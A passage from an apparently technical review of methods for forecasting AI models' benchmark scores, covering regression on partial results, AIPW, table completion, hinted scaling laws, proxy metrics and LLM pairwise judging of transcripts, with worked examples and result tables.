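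This also helps explain the method's poor results on the degree-8 polynomial, which technically meets the low-rank condition with nine terms. Some of those terms are hard to tell apart over the narrow training range, which makes σ very small and the bound very large. The polynomial also crosses zero eight times, and two of those crossings, at 1.2 and 1.5, are in the part of the test range that the network never saw. Netanyahu and colleagues did not report a test on a gentle quadratic, which would be a much better model of a benchmark trend, so the failure is not evidence that the method can't handle low-degree curves.

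### How far the differences reach

The coverage assumption limits how far beyond the data a prediction can go. The models in the running example span two tenfold steps of compute, which is enough for targets at 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. A target at 10²⁸ has no suitable anchor, because the network f was never trained on a difference of three steps and its output for one would be an extrapolation. In general, a target can be no further above the strongest measured model than the strongest is above the weakest.

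Netanyahu and colleagues found the same limit when they tested their predictions on a single synthetic curve, whose pattern repeated every three units and grew taller each time. The predictions stayed accurate for about one data width (the length of the training range) beyond the training range. A benchmark curve has no repeats to learn from, so one data width is better treated as an upper limit on accurate forecasts than as a distance at which to expect them.

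The support for a prediction also weakens before it reaches the limit. For the target at 10²⁷, the only possible anchor is the 10²⁵ model with a difference of two steps. The only measured rise of two steps starts at 10²³, and the only difference that occurs with both of these anchors is zero. That leaves three known entries:

| Anchor | No step | Two steps up |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 30% | 60% |
| 10²⁵ | 60% | ? |

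If each vector has one number, the missing entry is 60 × 60/30 = 120%, which is impossible. With longer vectors, the data do not determine the missing entry. The anchor and the difference both appear in the data, but in too few combinations to determine even a straight line.

The limit of one data width is too generous to help much in practice when the models span a wide range. In Owen's early backtest, it would allow extrapolation five orders of magnitude beyond the data, but his S-curves already had sizeable errors after one order of magnitude.

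A fitted straight line has no such limit, because its formula gives a value for any difference. But a forecaster who uses it at 10²⁸ assumes that the line continues that far, and no measured difference supports that assumption.

### Checks on real models

Equal differences in compute give unequal score gaps when some model families gain more from extra compute than others, as Ruan and colleagues found for Llama 2 and OPT. A forecaster can check for this by comparing the families' slopes, meaning their gains on the logit scale per tenfold increase in compute. On a 100-question benchmark, a slope calculated from scores of 30% and 60% two tenfold steps apart has a standard error of about 0.15 if the two errors are independent. The difference between two such slopes has a standard error of about 0.21. The slopes would have to differ by more than about 0.4, nearly two-thirds of the 0.63 slope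 in the running example, to give clear evidence of a real difference.

A more direct check is to leave out all but the weakest model of one family, fit the method to the other families, and predict the family's strongest model from its weakest. Repeating this for each family shows how large the errors are when a slope from one family is applied to another. If they are large, the forecaster should restrict or weight the pairs. Weighting was particularly important when Netanyahu and colleagues tested an artificial pattern in which only points a fixed distance apart had a simple relation. The network needed a few examples of suitable pairs to start from. For AI models, family labels could supply them.

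A ceiling makes the score gaps between models shrink as scores rise. To check for a ceiling, the forecaster plots the logit gain per step against the weaker model's score. If the gains shrink as scores rise, the assumed ceiling may be too high, and if they grow, it may be too low. In the running example, the gains are 0.65 and 0.61 with a ceiling of 100%, and 0.76 and 0.85 with a ceiling of 80%. With a ceiling of 90%, they are equal, and the forecasts for the three targets become 72%, 80% and 85%.

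That equality is weak evidence that the ceiling is 90%. On a 100-question test, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 0.5 with a ceiling of 100%, so the scores are compatible with all three ceilings. Rechecking the answer key for the questions that all the strongest models get wrong gives better evidence. If most of the key's answers to those questions are wrong or ambiguous, the ceiling is below 100%, and the share of faulty questions gives an estimate of how far below.

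A new training method can change how much a given increase in input raises scores. Ten times the compute may raise scores by one amount when developers use it for initial training and by another when they use part of it for reasoning. For example, a forecaster who treated GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as an ordinary pair would conclude that less compute is better. Forecasters can check for this by calculating the gain per step separately for pairs in which both models used the old method and pairs in which both used the new one. If the two gains agree, and pairs that mix the methods show a constant extra gap, adding one input that marks the method is enough to account for the change. If the gains disagree, only the new-method pairs are informative about a target trained with the new method.

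This check needs at least two models that use the new method, so it can't inform forecasts made before the method appears. For example, Ho and colleagues extended a trend from just before the first reasoning models, and its predictions were slightly too low.

The inputs may also leave out the cause of a gain. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate, for example, that new 13-billion-parameter models far outscored old ones of the same size on MATH Level 5. A forecaster who used only the number of parameters would predict no gap. To look for missing causes, the forecaster can measure the score gaps between pairs of models with nearly the same inputs. On a 100-question test, sampling error alone gives two equally able models a typical (root-mean-square) gap of about 7 points. If the typical measured gap is 15 points, the missing causes contribute about 9 points per model, and no method that uses only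 those inputs can have a typical error below that.

Plotting a method's errors against release date, developer and training method may show which inputs are missing. Release date and training compute are easy to add because they are numbers. Netanyahu and colleagues name the need for inputs with meaningful differences as a main limitation of their method, and one developer or architecture type cannot be subtracted from another. For such categories, the forecaster has to pair only models in the same category or replace the category with a measurement, such as a score on another benchmark.

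## Estimating a stronger model's score from part of its results

If the target model already exists, it can answer some of the benchmark's questions, or it may have results on other benchmarks. Running every test often takes too much computing. Zhang and colleagues cite 4,200 hours on AI chips to run one model with 176 billion parameters on HELM, a large collection of tests. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the missing results from the known ones, most obviously by using weaker models with complete results.

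### Averages and regressions

The simple average of the target's results on a random sample of questions does not depend on other models, so it works equally well whether or not the target is stronger than they are. But it is noisy. For a model with a true score of 70%, the average on 50 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points, and halving that error takes four times as many questions.

Results from other models can reduce the noise. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy questions, for example, the other models will also have done better on it than on the whole benchmark. One way to use this is a regression from the sampled answers to the full score:

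full score = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅₀s₅₀

Here sᵢ is 1 if a model answered question i correctly and 0 if it did not. The forecaster fits the weights w to models with complete results, using ridge regression to keep the weights small, and then estimates the target's score by substituting its 50 values of sᵢ.

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods, including the simple average and this regression. Some methods choose the questions instead of sampling them, for instance by grouping similar questions and taking one from each group. Two use item response theory. Another arranges the results in a grid of models and questions and uses principal components to fill in the target's missing entries. The table gives average errors in percentage points over the 19 benchmarks. "Similar" refers to the random split of models, and "stronger" to the capability split, in which results from the weakest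 half are used to predict the scores of the top 30%.

| Method | Similar, 50 questions | Stronger, 50 questions | Stronger, 100 questions | Stronger, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Regression that selects its own questions (lasso) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 15.3 | 14.6 |
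| Questions and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Representative questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Representative questions, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Table completion with principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
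| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Among similar models, regression on a random sample of questions had 37% less error than the simple average, averaged over the benchmarks. Keeping the best of 10,000 samples raised this reduction only to 42%. The best earlier method, which combines item response theory with a weighted average, reduced the error by 30%. Most of the gain therefore comes from learning how the answers relate to the full score rather than from choosing the questions.

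For stronger target models, increasing the sample from 50 questions to 200 cut the simple average's error by more than half but the regression's error by less than a fifth. Most of the regression's error is bias that comes from fitting it to weaker models, and testing the target on more questions does not remove that bias.

Ridge regression itself causes some of this bias. Its penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and if no measured model answered a question correctly, nothing in the data offsets that pull, so the question's weight is exactly zero. Suppose every measured model failed the same 15 of the 50 sampled questions. The target's predicted score would be the same whether it answered all 15 correctly or failed them all, even though these are the questions most likely to separate a stronger model from the rest.

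Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target was to the other models, using the agreement between their right and wrong answers beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

If two models score 60% and 80% and their successes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of questions. If they agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. The regression's errors tended to be larger for less similar targets, with a correlation between similarity and error size below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The simple average showed no such pattern.

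### Correcting the predictions with the sample

Zhang and colleagues brought augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) to this field as a remedy. Statisticians developed it for data with missing values, where "propensity" is the probability of observing a value. When questions are sampled at random, that probability is the same for all of them, which makes the method simple.

AIPW also uses a regression, but its data points are questions instead of models. It estimates how the target's success on a question depends on which weaker models answered it correctly, using the target's answers to the 50 sampled questions. It then predicts the target's result on every other question. Because the sample was random, these questions are of the same kind as the sampled ones. The forecaster therefore interpolates between questions instead of extrapolating from weak models to a strong one, even if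 the target is stronger than all the other models.

The predictions can still be wrong, so the method corrects them by their average error on the sampled questions. With N questions in the benchmark and n in the sample,

estimate = (1/N) Σ_all ŝ(z) + (1/n) Σ_sample [s(z) − ŝ(z)]

where s(z) is the target's actual result on question z and ŝ(z) is the predicted one. Zhang and colleagues write it in an equivalent form, as the sample average plus an adjustment for the sample's difficulty.

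Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the target model answers 35 of 50 sampled questions correctly, or 70%. The average prediction is 62% for the sampled questions and 58% for the whole benchmark. The predictions were 8 points too low on the sample, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 58 + 8 = 66%. This is 4 points below the model's score on the sample because, according to the predictions, the sample is 4 points easier than the whole benchmark.

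If the predictions were another 20 points too low on every question, because they came from models much weaker than the target, the two averages would be 42% and 38%, the correction would grow to 28 points, and the estimate would still be 66%. If the error varies from question to question, it won't cancel exactly, but the correction is still right on average, because a random sample tends to contain large and small errors in the same proportions as the full set of questions.

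This example treats the predictor as fixed in advance, whereas Zhang and colleagues fit it to the same 50 questions they use for the correction. If the regression has an unpenalised constant term, its errors on those questions average exactly zero, so the fit already makes the correction. The estimate can be slightly biased in small samples, but it is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true score as the sample grows, even if the predictions are poor.

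Protection against bias does not guarantee a more precise estimate. A useless predictor that gives every question a 58% chance of success has the same average on the sample and on the benchmark. The estimate is then 58 + 12 = 70%, which is just the sample average. Compared with the sample average, AIPW can reduce the variance by a share of at most

ρ²/(1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results across questions. In the example, this gives the following standard errors.

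| Correlation ρ | Standard error with 50 of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 0 (sample average) | 6.5 points |
| 0.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so moderately good predictions help little. In the tests with 50 questions, AIPW reduced the error by 30% for similar targets and by 13% for stronger ones. On a 1,000-question benchmark, these reductions would correspond to correlations of about 0.74 and 0.5. Weaker models' results are less useful for predicting which questions a much stronger model will fail.

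For stronger targets, AIPW still beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, and it was the only method with a smaller average error across the benchmarks. But with 50 questions its error was only 13% smaller, and asking about 15 more questions would reduce the simple average's error by as much. With 200 questions, AIPW's error was only 2% smaller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting benchmark scores from partial results fails for new models that may be better than any before, which is where evaluators need it most.

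Asking more questions is often better. For stronger targets, the average of 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. For similar targets, regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the average of 100 questions. The average errors Zhang and colleagues report therefore don't support their claim that doubling the sample also beats every method for similar targets.

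Neither method helps much if the target model answers every sampled question correctly. The regression then has no failures to fit, and both estimates are 100%. But a model with a true score of 95% would get all 50 questions right about 8% of the time. Its marks would then be the same as a perfect model's, though the way it writes its answers may provide more evidence.

### A stronger regression with the same weakness

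A better regression might have avoided these large errors. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes one that was more accurate than earlier methods on similar models. The method adds questions to the sample one at a time, choosing those whose results track the full score closely but overlap little with the results of questions already chosen. The regression also weights pairs of questions, because answering both correctly may mean more than the sum of the two successes.

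Tests of the method used seven datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with complete results from 30 models and each target model's answers to 10% of the questions. For the capability split, the 30 models came from the bottom half or the bottom 70%, and the targets were the top 30%. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models | Top 30%, from the bottom 70% | Top 30%, from the bottom half |
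|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions, regression with pairs | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, regression with pairs | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Item response theory combined with a weighted average | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The new regression had the lowest error for similar models, but its error was about six times as large when it used the bottom half of models to predict the top 30%. AIPW again did best on stronger targets, though its lead over the simple average was within the margin of error. The method that combines item response theory with a weighted average lost much less accuracy on these targets than the regressions did, probably because part of its estimate comes directly from the target's answers.

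The regression also got worse at ranking the targets, which matters to someone who only wants to know which of two new models is better. It put about 8% of pairs of similar models in the wrong order, but 24% of pairs of stronger models. For AIPW, the figure was about 12% in both cases.

Bowyer and colleagues then held out whole model families, such as Qwen or Llama, instead of the strongest models. The regression's error was 1.92 points for held-out families and 1.90 for families represented in its training data. A new developer or training recipe therefore added little error by itself when the measured models covered the same range of scores, and the capability split was hard because its target models were stronger than the measured ones.

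The choice of questions may add to this problem. The method favours questions of medium difficulty, which separate the measured models best but may all be easy for a much stronger one. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using such a sample for models significantly better or worse than those used to choose it.

### Completing a table of models and benchmarks

Often the target has taken several other benchmarks but none of the questions on the one the forecaster cares about. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* describes a method for this case, called BenchPress. It uses a table of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%, contain a score, and BenchPress fills in the rest in four steps:

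1. It converts percentage scores to the logit scale.
2. It subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that easy and hard benchmarks become comparable.
3. It fits the formula: prediction = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The two u values belong to the model and the two v values to the benchmark.
4. It converts the predictions back to ordinary scores.

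The model offset allows predictions above the highest measured score. Suppose the target's known results average two standard deviations above the mean. On another benchmark, the measured models' logit scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and the best model is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, with a score of 51%. Without the last two terms of the formula, the target's predicted logit is −1 + 2 × 0.7 = 0.4, or a score of 60%.

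The last two terms describe strengths that the offsets miss. Two dimensions gave the best predictions of hidden scores. They also explained more than 90% of the variation between models in blocks of the table with no missing scores, though these blocks were small, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13. In the completed table, the first dimension is close to general capability, and every benchmark contributes to it in the same direction. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search.

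When half of each model's scores were hidden at random, the median error was 4.6 points. Different testing software can change a public score by more than 5 points, so a much smaller error may not be achievable with such data. GPT-5.5 predicted the same hidden scores from the results of five similar models, with a median error of 4.7 points when it wasn't given the names of the models and benchmarks. With the names, its error was 3.5 points, but it may have memorized some of the published scores.

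A stricter test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress used only the scores of models released earlier, plus one, five or ten of the target model's own scores. The reported median errors were 9.20, 4.83 and 2.57 points, respectively.

The last two figures understate the prediction error because the calculation counts every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a target has 30 known scores and ten are revealed, a third of the errors are automatically zero. The median over all 30 is then roughly the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 hidden scores, so about three quarters of the real predictions missed by more. With only one revealed score, the effect is negligible, so 9.20 points is a fair estimate of the typical error. The same counting lowers the paper's figure of 3.93 points for predicting a model's other results from five well-chosen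 benchmarks.

Later models are also not necessarily stronger, so this test is not a capability split. Zhang and colleagues did run a capability split on table completion, using a table of questions instead of benchmarks, and the error of table completion rose from 3.7 to 14.9 points. BenchPress uses different data and a different formula, so its error might not rise as much, but the test on later models does not rule out a similar failure.

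Such a failure is plausible because BenchPress has a known weakness. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports that it cannot reliably predict a model's scores unless the table includes another model with a similar pattern of strengths. In one experiment, removing every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target's made the predictions worse. Removing all models from the target's developer had no clear effect, which fits Bowyer and colleagues' result for new families. In another experiment, the newest third of the models was harder to predict from the oldest third than from the middle third. High-scoring models were easier to predict than low-scoring ones, but the table included other strong models.

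A forecaster can identify some doubtful predictions in advance. In the paper, a small model is trained to estimate each prediction's error from how much several prediction methods disagree and how much related data the table contains. Among the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. This rating was also tested by hiding scores at random, so it may overstate the reliability of predictions for a model stronger than all the others.

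Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on more than a million artificial tables to fill in missing entries. The network explained more of the variation in scores than kernel ridge regression, the method Bowyer and colleagues use, on two collections of benchmark results, one of them BenchPress's, but less on two others. They did not report results for a capability split.

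Table completion also lacks AIPW's safeguard against prediction error. AIPW can correct its predictions because its sampled questions are drawn at random from the benchmark. A target's published results come from other benchmarks, which were not chosen at random, so the average prediction error on them may differ from the error on the benchmark being predicted. The forecaster can check the prediction by giving the target 50 random questions from that benchmark. If table completion predicts 80% and the target answers 30 of the 50 correctly, the gap is 20 points, about three times the sample's standard error, and the forecaster should trust the sample.

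## Benchmarks on which models score near zero or near full marks

The target model's answers to a random sample of questions are good evidence of its benchmark score when it gets some right and some wrong. If the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy, nearly every model gets the same score on the sample, and the scores of older models show no trend either. Forecasters then need another measurement that varies between models even when their scores are the same.

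### Why flat scores don't determine a curve

Suppose three models, trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, all fail every question on a 100-question benchmark. Two S-curves both put the largest model's true success rate at 0.25%, but one rises by 1 on the logit scale for each tenfold increase in compute and the other rises by 6. The chance that all three models score zero is 69% under the slow curve and 78% under the fast one, so the results hardly favour either. But for a model trained with 10²³ operations, the slow curve predicts a score of 0.7% and the fast one 50%.

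In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, an S-curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on a set of AIME competition problems, but it scored 12%.

The curve is as poorly determined near full marks as it is near zero, but near full marks the forecaster wants to know how well the next model would do on harder questions.

### Repeated attempts

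One way to measure weak models is to let them attempt each problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts, but the test then takes 1,000 times as much compute. According to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, the number of attempts affects both the fitted curve and how well it extrapolates. More attempts don't always improve forecasts. In the GSM8K backtest described at the start, forecasts of success within 10,000 attempts were reliable over a smaller increase in compute than forecasts for fewer attempts.

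Success within repeated attempts may also measure a different ability from average accuracy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* ranked seven weak models on part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level academic questions. The rank correlation between average accuracy and success within five attempts was 0.62, but it fell to 0.05 with 50 attempts.

### Hints as a second input

Hinted scaling laws make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. The hint level H is zero for the original benchmark and rises as the model gets more help. The paper tests three kinds of hint:

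- **Truncation** shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- **Masking** shows it the whole solution with some of the words hidden at random.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, called the teacher, influence the choice of each token. A higher H gives the teacher more weight.

The worked solutions leave out the final answer so that the model can't simply copy it. The forecaster tests the small models at many hint levels and fits one formula to all the results:

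accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, A and B are the top and bottom of an S-curve, and F is a floor for models that cannot yet do the task. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ is the increase in C that has the same effect on the score as one unit of help. To predict a larger model's score on the original benchmark, the forecaster enters the logarithm of its compute as C and sets H to zero.

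An invented example shows how this works, with F and B set to 0% and A to 100%.

| Hint level | Model at 10¹⁹ | Model at 10²⁰ | Target at 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% | |
| 0.5 | 5% | 18% | |
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.1% | ? |

On the bottom row, both small models score too close to zero to show a trend. On the other rows, the larger model, which has ten times the compute, scores about 1.5 higher on the logit scale. Going from no hint to a full hint adds 6 to either model's logit, as much as four tenfold increases in compute. The 10²⁰ model has a logit of 1.5 with a full hint, which implies −4.5 without one. The target model has three more tenfold increases in compute, which add 4.5, so its predicted logit without a hint is 0, a score of 50%.

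The prediction assumes that compute has the same effect with and without hints, and that the effect continues up to the target. The measured results support the first assumption only roughly. Lines connecting the combinations of compute and hints that gave equal accuracy were close to parallel for some model families but flattened at the lowest accuracies for others.

To be useful for forecasting, a hint must leave work that a better model can do and a worse one cannot. Suppose the tester instead replaced a share H of the model's answers with the correct ones. A model with an unaided accuracy of a would score H + (1 − H)a, so two models that both score zero unaided would get identical scores at every hint level, even if one was much closer to solving the problems. The paper proves that no forecaster can gain from hints whose effect depends only on the unaided score.

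### How well the hinted forecasts did

The most detailed test used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with the same recipe, using between 3×10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored 0.5% to 2% on GSM8K. The researchers used logit mixing, and the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had seen the solution.

Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of the 10²³-operation model to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%. An S-curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. An S-curve fitted to just the three smallest models gave a prediction that was too high. Errors in both directions would be expected when the data barely constrain the curve.

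This is extrapolation over a factor of 1,000 in compute, far more than the earlier GSM8K backtest could support. The result held across nine choices of which models to include in the fit, with an average error of 3.3 points and a maximum of 6.6. But the researchers had averaged three training runs at every level of compute below the target. With only one run at each level, the average error rose to 10.2 points. Few developers train every small model three times, and those who don't could lose most of the advantage. All nine forecasts are also for the same target model and benchmark.

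Predicting accuracy from loss did not solve the problem on Delphi. The researchers fitted one curve from compute to loss on the worked solutions and another from loss to accuracy. The small models' accuracies were all near zero, so the second curve stayed flat and its forecasts were 16 to 24 points too low.

Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, so the researchers could also try them on families of post-trained models. They averaged the forecasts from these two kinds of hint and compared the result with an ordinary S-curve on GSM8K, AIME and HLE. The averaged forecast had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the S-curve, and was better in 17 of 19 comparisons. The main comparison leaves out cases where every model in the family already scored above zero, where an ordinary curve has a trend to follow.

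The average also benefits from errors that cancel. On Delphi, when the target had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts were much too high. These errors may not cancel on another benchmark. Very weak models can also fail to use the help. No Delphi model below 10²² operations scored above 12% with truncation, even when it saw the entire worked solution.

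A teacher can cause the opposite problem. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models sometimes scored higher than large ones at the same hint level. A weak model often assigns nearly equal probabilities to several possible next tokens, so the teacher can change its output more easily than a larger model's. Rescaling the teacher's influence largely corrected this and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 points to 4.8, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the failure.

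### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise some of the right steps. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure this by giving the model a complete solution written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. At each token, they record how well the model's predictions match what the expert wrote next. One measure, for example, is whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices. They then take a weighted average over the solution:

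proxy = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

Here mₜ is the measure at token t and wₜ is its weight, which can be higher for rare tokens or where the model's predictions are uncertain. Ten measures and eight ways of weighting give 80 possible proxies. The calculation takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate text.

They tested the proxies on versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different stages in its training. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they used versions from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. They chose each benchmark's proxy by fitting candidates to the earlier half of those versions and checking how well each candidate predicted the later half. The table gives errors in percentage points.

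| Benchmark | From a proxy | From loss | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxies had less than half the average error of the other two inputs, and their median error was 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 and 4.7 for the others. But a proxy was the best input on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe the proxy forecasts as comparable even where another input was more accurate, which is hard to accept for OpenBookQA or ARC Easy.

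The evidence comes from a single training run of one 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show that the relation holds between small models and large ones. Patel and colleagues also did not predict accuracy on difficult reasoning benchmarks. They extrapolated only the proxies there, over about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range. To turn a proxy into a score, the forecaster still needs some models that score above zero. Hinted scaling laws avoid this requirement because the hinted scores are already accuracies, and setting H to zero gives the unaided score.

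*Before They Can Solve* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming agents, which use software tools to complete tasks in many steps. Many models can't do this before post-training because they fail to write valid commands for the tools. The paper uses successful attempts by post-trained agents to judge the models those agents were trained from. On ten pairs of models, its rankings agreed closely with the post-trained models' results on SWE-bench Verified. The rankings help a developer choose which model to post-train, but they don't predict the score it will reach.

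### Tasks with no scores to extend

All these methods need a benchmark and correct solutions to its problems. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter, considers tasks that no model can do at all, some of which have no good benchmark. For such tasks, Erdil argues, forecasters should start from the task's difficulty and the resources it requires. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable once models have some minimal competence at a task.

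His evidence is a series of forecasts based on the assumption that future AI would be a better version of current AI. In a 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks that a programmer could specify step by step. Later systems learned many tasks without anyone writing down or understanding the procedure. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and could not do. It left out programming, mathematics and image generation, all prominent AI abilities by 2025.

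Erdil's alternative uses the human brain as proof that a task is possible with certain resources. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. Developers already have that much compute but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and he estimates that it could not physically have used more than 10⁴⁵ operations to do so.

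He then assumes that the computation needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between what developers have already used and 10⁴⁵. If they have used 10³⁰ and will increase that a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15 remaining factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning, then argues that the figure should be considerably higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

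The argument is a good reason not to forecast a score of zero just because earlier models scored zero, but it is a much weaker forecasting method than the ones above. The 20% comes almost entirely from the assumption of equal likelihood, and it is a probability of human-level AI rather than a score on a particular test. Erdil's examples show that extrapolation has failed on new kinds of task, but he offers no comparable record for the alternative. The best-known forecast of this type that he cites, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, cannot yet be checked.

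### Comparing correct answers

A benchmark still provides information after every model scores 100%, because models can reach the same correct answer in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts, the full records of how models solved the questions, can be used to estimate the models' ability on harder questions.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each test, seven or eight models from one half-year served as reference models with known capabilities, and eight from the next served as targets. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. They used item response theory to measure every model's true capability on the remaining, harder questions. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct answers to saturated questions, so they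 could not use a target's failures as evidence.

The most accurate method was pairwise judging. A language model, chosen from the three strongest reference models, reads two correct transcripts for the same question and decides which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, in case it favours whichever comes first. The forecaster turns these choices into a capability estimate in four steps:

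1. Count how often the judge prefers the target to a given reference model. If it does so in w of n comparisons, calculate ℓ = ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1)). The added ones keep the result finite when one model always wins.
2. Have the judge compare the reference models with each other. Their capabilities are known, so these comparisons show how much ℓ rises for each unit of difference in capability. Call this number k, the judge's sensitivity.
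3. Estimate the target's capability as the reference model's capability plus ℓ/k.
4. Average the estimates from all the reference models and benchmarks, with more weight on benchmarks where the judge's choices followed capability closely. The average also includes the reference models' mean capability, which keeps an estimate based on little evidence near that mean.

Suppose k is 0.8 and the judge prefers the target to a reference model of capability 1.0 in 70 of 100 comparisons. Then ℓ is 0.83, and the estimate is 1.0 + 0.83/0.8 = 2.04. If the judge also prefers the target to a model of capability 0.2 in 82 of 100 comparisons, the second estimate is also 2.04. This is a form of difference-based regression in which each reference model is an anchor and the judge's preferences replace the input difference. The estimate can therefore be higher than the capability of every reference model.

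In one published comparison, two models correctly answered a physics question about the possible energies of a quantum system. The weaker model relied on a standard result, while the stronger one derived it. The judge preferred the derivation regardless of which answer came first, although the derivation contained a mistake that the judge never mentioned. When the judge rated each transcript separately from 1 to 10, it gave both a 6. Direct comparison distinguished the answers when separate ratings did not, but the judge seems to have rewarded the presence of a derivation more than its correctness. A developer could probably raise a model's estimated capability by training it to write longer derivations, without making it more capable.

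### Accuracy of the judge's estimates

The table gives mean squared errors for the 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline assigns every target the average capability of the reference models. The last column shows the results under a much stricter rule, which counts a question as saturated only if every reference and target model answered it correctly.

| Subject | Baseline | Pairwise judging | Judging error as a share of baseline, strict rule |
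|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 118% |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 40% |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 | 49% |

The root-mean-square error was about 0.5 units for pairwise judging and 1.2 for the baseline. It was between about 0.9 and 1.0 for the other methods, which used text features such as length, numerical summaries of the transcripts, or separate ratings. The gain from pairwise judging was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Under the strict rule, which is closer to a benchmark that every new model completes, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in science. Coding and cybersecurity tasks take many steps, so two successful transcripts can differ much more than two answers to a short science question.

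The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than the average of the previous group. In coding, the paper's overall capability estimates imply that the average model gained about 1.2 units between the first and second halves of 2025. Adding the same gain again would have predicted the average for early 2026 to within about 0.2 units. Unlike this trend, pairwise judging can also distinguish between the new models, but the paper does not compare the two methods.

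Developers of leading commercial models usually hide their models' reasoning, and removing the reasoning from coding transcripts raised the judge's error from 0.18 to 0.62. The judge still beat the baseline on all six commercial models tested in coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

### Stronger models and different models

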